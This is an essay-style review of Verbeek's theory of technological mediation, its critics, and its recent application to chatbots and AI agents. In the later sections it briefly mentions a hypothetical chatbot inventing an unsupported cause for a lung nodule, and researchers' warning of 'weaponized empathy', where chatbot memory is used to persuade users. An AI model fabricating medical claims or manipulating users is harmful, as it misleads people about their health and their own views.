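Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology* (2011) considers what the theory in *What Things Do* implies for ethics. As van der Burg (2013) explains, ethicists of technology have usually treated artifacts as morally neutral instruments and examined the choices of the people who make and use them. Verbeek examines what the artifacts contribute to those choices. He argues that if artifacts help to shape how people act and what they perceive, they also help to shape moral decisions, and designers should take this into account.

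His main example is again obstetric ultrasound, which presents the fetus as a possible patient and the parents as people who must decide what to do. Even declining the scan is a decision, although no scan forces anyone to have an abortion. Verbeek points out that nobody planned to put parents in this position. Ultrasound's developers were not explicitly aiming for medical diagnosis, and certainly not trying to change abortion practices. The example extends his account of perception to ethics, because a new way of seeing the fetus also gives parents a new responsibility.

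Drawing on the late work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Verbeek defines freedom as the ability to relate to whatever influences one's life, rather than the absence of influence. Parents would exercise this freedom by considering how a prenatal scan affects their view of the pregnancy, and whether they want it to. Verbeek can thus partly answer liberal critics. If products influence people anyway, a designer who ignores the influence does not leave them any freer, though this argument does not settle who may decide which influences are good.

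Evan Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduced a 2012 symposium on the book. Ihde found Verbeek's position so close to his own that he compared reading it to looking in a mirror. But he doubted that designers could build morality into products, because artifacts are multistable and people use them in ways that designers do not foresee. Verbeek agreed that nobody can fully predict how people will use a product, but replied that industrial designers have methods for making an educated guess and therefore a responsibility to make one.

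Selinger observed that Verbeek draws on phenomenology and actor-network theory but leaves out cognitive science and behavioural economics, an omission that matters for the educated guess. For example, Sigrid Smits designed a couch for Eternally Yours with a pattern stitched into the velour that gradually appears with wear. A phenomenologist can describe how the couch seems to renew itself as it ages, but designers also need to know whether its owners will keep it longer than another couch, which is a question for psychologists.

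### Can an artifact share in moral agency?

The most disputed claim in *Moralizing Technology* is that people and technologies share moral agency, the capacity to act in ways that are morally right or wrong. Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be able to form intentions and to be free to carry them out. Verbeek reinterprets both conditions. "Intentionality" comes from the Latin *intendere*, to direct, and because artifacts direct people's actions and experiences, he concludes that people and artifacts share in it. He also attributes freedom to combinations of people and technologies, though he denies that an artifact can be free by itself. In a shooting, for example, he attributes agency to the shooter and the gun together, much as Latour had.

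Peterson and Spahn (2011) object that giving artifacts a share in moral agency conflicts with how people assign responsibility. They discuss a 2010 bomb attack by a Mrs Abdarchmanova. She was at least partly responsible, and so perhaps were the people in the Caucasus who helped her. A few people might even include Alfred Nobel, who invented the chemical used in many bombs. But Peterson and Spahn consider it absurd to hold the bomb responsible. If moral agency brings responsibility with it, the bomb can have no share in moral agency.

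Martin Peterson developed the criticism in the 2012 symposium. Verbeek attributes a form of intentionality to binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners because they help to shape new experiences. Peterson replies that the Matterhorn also gives climbers experiences they could not have otherwise, yet nobody concludes that a mountain has morally relevant intentionality. Verbeek's criterion does not refer to a thing's origin, so it cannot exclude the mountain on the grounds that people made binoculars for a purpose and did not make the Matterhorn. Peterson is also puzzled by the gun example, in which Verbeek locates agency in the assembly but insists that this does not diminish human responsibility. This seems to mean that a single shot has two agents.

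Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objected to inferring that a part has agency because the whole does. Even if the shooter and the gun together have agency, the gun need not have any, just as a person's ability to think does not imply that the person's leg can think. Van de Poel also doubted that agency was the right concept. We can say that laws and social structures influence behaviour and are open to moral judgement without calling them moral agents.

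Verbeek answered that his critics were attacking a claim he had never made, that things by themselves are moral agents. He added that people by themselves are not moral agents either, since technology helps to shape the circumstances in which they make moral decisions. In his view, people who recognize this influence can still take responsibility for what they do, and they become more responsible because understanding what a technology does allows them to help change it. He argued against Peterson that nobody's intentions fully explain the moral role of ultrasound.

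That last argument is aimed at a position Peterson had not quite taken. Peterson mentioned purposeful origin as a possible difference between binoculars and mountains, but did not claim that it makes artifacts morally significant. The Matterhorn remains a good counterexample to the criterion as Verbeek stated it. Verbeek comes close to a better answer when he writes that ultrasound needs an "intentional future", meaning that people can redesign the technology and the practices around it, which they cannot do with the Matterhorn. This difference gives people a reason to take responsibility for scanners, but it does not show that scanners share in agency.

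Verbeek's reply also narrows the dispute with van de Poel. He now says things have a share in moral agency without being moral agents, while van de Poel says they are morally significant without having agency. For a designer or a hospital, the two descriptions have much the same consequences. Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), published in a volume Verbeek co-edited, proposes an alternative vocabulary. The remaining disagreement is about people, since one can accept that a scan influences the parents' decision and still hold that the parents alone are the agents who make it.

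### Power and social structure

Critics on the left objected instead that Verbeek pays too little attention to politics. Verbeek responded in *Resistance is futile* (2013) by examining Feenberg, who combines phenomenology with neo-Marxism. In Verbeek's reading, Feenberg treats power mainly as oppression from which people need to free themselves. Verbeek again follows Foucault in holding that power relations help to make people who they are, rather than threatening them from outside. He compares opposing technology to opposing gravity or language, which are part of the basis of human life. He accepts that some roles technologies play are undesirable, but does not think that pitting humanity against technology is the most productive way to change them.

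The comparison with gravity leaves out a Marxist's main concern, because no company owns gravity or profits from it. In *Technological Mediation and Power*, Bantwal Rao, Jongerden and colleagues (2015) start from autonomist Marxism, a current associated with Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, and understand power in terms of class struggle. They use Foucault too, but take from him the idea of biopower, or power over life itself. For them, resistance means subverting the technically mediated circuit of production, which goes much further than redesigning a product or reflecting on its influence.

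Moses's overpasses illustrate the disagreement, though the story about them is doubtful. In *What Things Do*, Verbeek uses them to show that an artifact's effect depends on its context (p. 117). A Marxist would also ask why one planner could decide who reached the beach, and why some families could not afford a car. Verbeek can describe what the overpasses did to travellers in terms of invitation and inhibition, but those terms do not cover the Marxist's questions.

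Pieter Lemmens, one of Bantwal Rao's co-authors, made a similar criticism of information technology and concluded that people urgently need to regain their "social autonomy". In a published comment, Verbeek called the analysis erudite but rather gloomy, and questioned whether it covered every political aspect of these technologies. He argued that technologies also help shape political engagement, interaction, power and social awareness. This treats power as something that artifacts mediate, so a researcher could study how a particular technology affects who takes part in a political decision. His reply does not explain why some people own the technology and others only use it.

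Robert Rosenberger (2024) wants to take the political work further. In *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, he argues that phenomenologists of technology should contribute to the aims of political activism, and that the concept of technological mediation is one contribution they can make.

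## Use of the theory on digital and AI systems, 2008 to 2026

Ihde's four relations suit artifacts that people wear, read, operate or leave running in the background, but they suit a pacemaker or a room full of sensors less well. Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, traced the difficulty to the dashes in Ihde's schemas, which join two terms without specifying the connection. He examined two of the dashes and found a further relation behind each.

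### Relations beyond Ihde's four

The embodiment relation, written (I–technology) → world, describes the use of glasses and telephones, which people can put down. An artificial heart valve, or an implanted chip that improves a visually impaired person's sight, becomes part of the body. Verbeek also includes antidepressants, which change a person's mood from within. For such cases he replaces the dash with a slash and calls the relation a cyborg relation. With a hearing aid, one can still distinguish what the person and the device each contribute to the experience. Verbeek argues that this is impossible once the two have merged, so the experience belongs to a new entity with its own "hybrid intentionality".

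Some of his examples fit this definition poorly. A pacemaker keeps its owner alive without obviously changing how the owner sees or hears. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a course text from the University of Twente, calls the relation "fusion" and adds the cochlear implant, which enables deaf people to hear, as an example. But *Embodying a translation technology*, a paper on that implant, concludes that the wearer's relationship to the world "defies easy categorization". Wearers can also remove the external part and compare what they hear with and without it.

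*Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* raises a more basic objection. Verbeek's general theory holds that people and technologies constitute each other, but the idea of a merger seems to presuppose something exclusively human that technology only later mediates. Verbeek could answer that earlier technologies have already formed the person who receives an implant. In the 2008 article, he remarks that people would interpret the world very differently without writing. That answer removes the inconsistency but makes the cyborg relation less distinctive, since an implant would then differ from glasses mainly in being inside the body.

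The other dash joins technology and world in the hermeneutic relation, I → (technology–world). Verbeek replaces it with an arrow because instruments are also directed at particular aspects of reality. Ihde's example was a sound recorder, which picks up background noise that a listener hardly hears while attending to the sounds that matter. Someone who plays the recording is directed at the result of the recorder's directedness. Verbeek calls this combination of human and technological directedness composite intentionality.

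Verbeek illustrates composite intentionality with the work of Dutch artists. Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours, so a passing animal or a ripple on a lake leaves no trace. The group De Realisten makes stereoscopic photographs of identically shaped objects in different materials, such as wood and bronze. Through 3D equipment, viewers see a realistic, solid object that exists nowhere. Verbeek calls the intentionality in this second example "constructive", because the camera produces a new reality instead of showing an existing one.

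Verbeek later extended the list in the opposite direction, toward the environment. In a video for the Twente course on FutureLearn, he describes fusion and immersion as his additions to Ihde's relations. The course text also includes augmentation.

| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborg, or fusion | (I/technology) → world | Implanted chip |
| Composite | I → (technology → world) | Long-exposure photograph |
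| Immersion | I ↔ technology/world | Hospital bed that detects a fall |
| Augmentation | (I–technology) → world → (technology–world) | Google Glass |

In an immersion relation, the surroundings register what people do and respond to it, unlike ordinary central heating. One example is a "persuasive mirror" for doctors' waiting rooms, a camera and screen linked to the patient's medical record by face recognition. It shows patients how their faces will look in five years if they keep smoking or eating too much. FutureLearn puts "perceive" and "act" in quotation marks when applying them to such environments, which leaves open how literally to take the comparison with people.

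Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. Wearers looked through the glasses at the street and read information about it on the display, so they had an embodiment relation and a hermeneutic relation at the same time. The course text describes these relations as parallel, but the schema makes them look like successive steps.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

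Verbeek and his colleague Olya Kudina also used Google Glass to study how a technology affects moral values. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek 2019) addresses the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Mediation theory complicates the dilemma because the technology may meanwhile change the values by which people judge it.

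Kudina and Verbeek looked for changes in the meaning of values while they were happening. They examined how people described the value of privacy in online discussions about Google Glass, and found that people gave privacy new meanings in response to the device rather than applying a fixed standard to it. They call this "morality in the making" and present their method as a modest, evidence-based form of anticipation.

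The study cannot show how common any of these meanings was, because people who post about a new gadget are not a representative sample of the public. The result also creates a problem for ethics, because if a device changes what people mean by privacy, their later approval of it is weak evidence that it met their earlier standard.

Verbeek worked out these relations before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. He then moved toward administration, becoming rector of the University of Amsterdam in October 2022 (University of Amsterdam, *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW*, 2026), shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2026 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him president. Other researchers, including Kudina, have applied the theory to language models.

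### Living with a chatbot for a month

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) brings together three studies from the summer of 2025. The team works in human-computer interaction rather than philosophy, and wants researchers to ask both how it felt to use an AI system and how well the system performed. Two of the studies used Day, a humanlike chatbot the team had built.

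In the first study, 22 people chatted with Day for a month and then took part in a three-stage interview. They reread their conversations and marked notable moments, then read anonymized excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's internal workings, including its profile of them, its stored memories and its conversational goals. Half of them said Day had its own agenda. After seeing the goals, all of them revised their view of Day, but they went on using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". Participants felt guilty after trolling Day and relieved when it set boundaries. One woman had built a warm relationship with Day in Italian. When a technical reset wiped its memory and changed its gender, she felt she had lost her "bestie".

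Yun and colleagues call the participants' attitude "pragmatic anthropomorphism", by which they mean treating the chatbot as a social partner while keeping in mind that it is artificial. They conclude that, in Ihde's terms, the participants' relation to Day alternated between alterity and embodiment. The evidence for alterity is good, especially the guilt and the sense of loss. The phrase "Day wanted depth" adds little, since people also say that a car does not want to start. The evidence for embodiment is weaker, because someone can use Day as a tool without perceiving the world through it, as they would through glasses.

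The second study tested how well Day could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty participants compared the AI's inferences with their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated moderately (about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank), and 63.6% of the AI's scores were within one point of the participant's. Participants also rated answers to moral dilemmas without knowing how the system had produced them. On personalized questions, a version based on the participant's chats reached 77% alignment, compared with 25% for one with deliberately inverted values.

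Five of the twenty participants preferred the AI's portrait to their own questionnaire results. One woman said she always picked "something in the middle" on surveys, which she attributed to Korean habits of answering. Others found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, and several noticed that they were deferring to a machine. Thirteen left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, though participants distinguished understanding values from having them.

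A chatbot changed what some people took their own values to be, which is direct evidence for a modest version of Verbeek's claim that artifacts help to form the people who use them. The study does not establish whether the change lasted. Nor does it establish whether the new portraits were more accurate, because they were judged against a questionnaire that these participants had come to doubt. Yun and colleagues warn that the memory and personalization that make a chatbot helpful can also be used to persuade its users, a danger they call "weaponized empathy".

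### New concepts for language models

Two further works from 2026 propose concepts and report no experiments. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) considers computers on which a language model writes the software while a person is using it. In one invented scene, someone sketches a garden on a tablet that has no gardening program. The model adds a slider for the seasons, animates the pond, suggests a water filter and offers to share the drawing with a friend.

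Rost finds all four of Ihde's relations in this scene. The stylus is embodied, the slider needs reading, the suggestions seem to come from someone else and the simulation runs in the background. But none of the four relations describes an artifact that takes shape during use, so Rost adds one called co-disclosure, with the schema human ↔ language model ↔ computer. Rost also extends Ihde's idea of multistability to cover new uses that the model generates as the person draws, unlike those of the typewriter, which people found themselves.

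Rost counts co-disclosure as the fifth relation, though Verbeek had already counted the cyborg relation as the fifth in 2008. Co-disclosure may not be needed as a separate relation, since one could say that the person has an alterity relation with the model, which supplies a slider, and then a hermeneutic relation with the slider. However, this description leaves out how quickly each stroke of the stylus can change the tool. Whether people experience the process as one relation or as several in turn is an empirical question, and Rost calls for studies of how people use such systems.

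*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) addresses the objection that mediation theory neglects politics. It examines the autobiographical sketch that a chatbot writes when a user asks it to "describe me", using published accounts rather than new data. One blogger found that ChatGPT's flattering portrait "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, people posted their own portraits, joked about them and noticed how similar they were.

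Longo and Kudina infer from such accounts that users first enjoy feeling recognized by the chatbot, then notice and correct errors, and then share the result with others. Over time, users learn what to expect and how to phrase their requests. Following the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, Longo and Kudina hold that political meaning arises when something appears before many people who can judge it. On this view, a chat that seems private is already political because it draws on shared language and helps set standards for how people present themselves.

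They also reject the idea that the politics of AI is hidden in a "black box" that researchers must open. They think this confuses how a system works with what is at stake in its use. Drivers for ride-hailing companies, for example, have learned to manipulate surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

These cases are good evidence that people can judge a system without knowing its internal workings, but they are not good evidence that such knowledge would add little. Only half of Day's users had reported that the chatbot had an agenda before the researchers revealed its goals, and everyone's view of it changed afterwards. Reddit users could see that their portraits resembled one another, but they could not find out why by comparing them. Longo and Kudina recommend studying people's experiences alongside audits of models and data, so in practice they are closer to their opponents than their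 argument about the black box suggests.

### An illustration: a chatbot and a medical letter

To see how well the book's own vocabulary fits a chatbot, suppose a woman receives a letter from the hospital after a lung scan. It mentions a small nodule and recommends another scan in a year. She pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks what it means.

The chatbot amplifies the general meaning of the medical terms and the usual reasons for a second scan. It reduces whatever the letter leaves out, such as the image itself, her medical history and how worried the doctor is. It invites further questions, including some she would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. It may inhibit a call to the hospital by reassuring her, or lead her to call with better questions. As with Verbeek's example of the personal digital assistant on the train, these terms can describe both outcomes but can't be used to predict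 which will occur. Either way, she will meet her doctor as someone who has already looked into her own case.

Her relation to the chatbot is hermeneutic because she reads a text that represents the condition of her lungs, much as she would read a thermometer. It is also an alterity relation because she asks the chatbot questions and gets replies. Ihde allows one relation to give way to another, but here each reply belongs to both at once. She can therefore mistake a reassuring tone, which belongs to the conversation, for information about the nodule.

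Verbeek's composite relation describes another part of the case, because the chatbot selects what to present and the patient is directed at that selection. Longo and Kudina report that the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom calls this "double mediation", because the person perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. A thermometer's designer decides in advance what it will show, but the chatbot's selection also depends on how the patient phrases her question. The chatbot may mention a cause for the nodule that has no basis in the letter. Its answer would then resemble the photographs by De Realisten, which show an object that does not exist. Visitors to an exhibition can know this, but the patient may not know that the letter doesn't support the cause.

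### Quasi-others and the people behind them

In the 2005 book, Verbeek follows Ihde in holding that a technology is never a genuine other (p. 127). Day's users mostly fit that description, since they responded to the technology socially but still regarded it as artificial. Ihde's contrast between a car and a disobedient horse is less convincing now, because a chatbot can also refuse a request. If Verbeek's claim rests on behaviour of this kind, it needs revising. It may instead mean that a chatbot has no experiences of its own, but that is a claim about what the system is, which a study of how the system appears to its users cannot settle.

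Verbeek also does not examine the network of people and things that produced an artifact (pp. 166, 170). This omission matters little for a speed bump, because the engineers have finished by the time a driver arrives. But a chatbot's developers can change it between conversations. The woman who lost her "bestie" felt the effect of such a change while she was still using the chatbot, and an account limited to her and Day could describe her loss but not explain it.

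Later work only partly fixes this. Rost considers training data, safety filters, interface design and fine-tuning, which is further training that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. In the case of the medical letter, developers' decisions in these areas affect how readily the chatbot advises the woman to call her doctor. Rost adds that users may not even be able to imagine a possibility that a system never offers. This brings the developers back into the account, but it does not connect a particular answer with a particular decision. Yun and colleagues could show participants the goals behind Day's conversation because they had built Day. Researchers who study a commercial chatbot would need the company's cooperation to do the same.

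### Agents that work unattended

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for instructions, raise a different difficulty. Verbeek describes relations from the position of the person involved, but an agent may change a company's software overnight, when nobody is in that position because the person who assigned the task is asleep. Central heating also runs unattended, but the people in the house feel the warmth. In the immersion relation, too, the technology responds to someone who is present.

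The theory can still describe what happens when someone assigns the task and later examines the result. The third study Yun and colleagues report concerns this kind of examination. Five senior software engineers helped choose a debugging task that called for experienced judgement. Ten junior engineers then attempted it with Cursor, an AI coding agent, and five other senior engineers reviewed both the code and the juniors' instructions to the agent. Engineers treated such agents as collaborators that seemed to reason and decide, and junior engineers could feel like frauds when they relied on AI-written code.

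Yun and colleagues propose making these "prompt-and-code reviews" routine, so that engineers remain answerable for the work and keep learning from it. In Verbeek's terms, the record gives reviewers a hermeneutic relation to work they did not see. The researchers leave open whether such reviews would help people learn or become a bureaucratic burden. The juniors in the study were at their desks while the agent worked, so the study did not test what happens when nobody is watching.

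A record of instructions and code also contains little information about people elsewhere whom the agent's actions affect. Mediation theory can include those people once they encounter the results, just as it includes the wheelchair user at the revolving door. It is less useful for the steps in between, when one program passes work to another. Latour's term "association" covers such steps because it doesn't require a person to experience them. Verbeek dropped the term in 2005 in favor of more precise words, which do not apply to a link between two programs.
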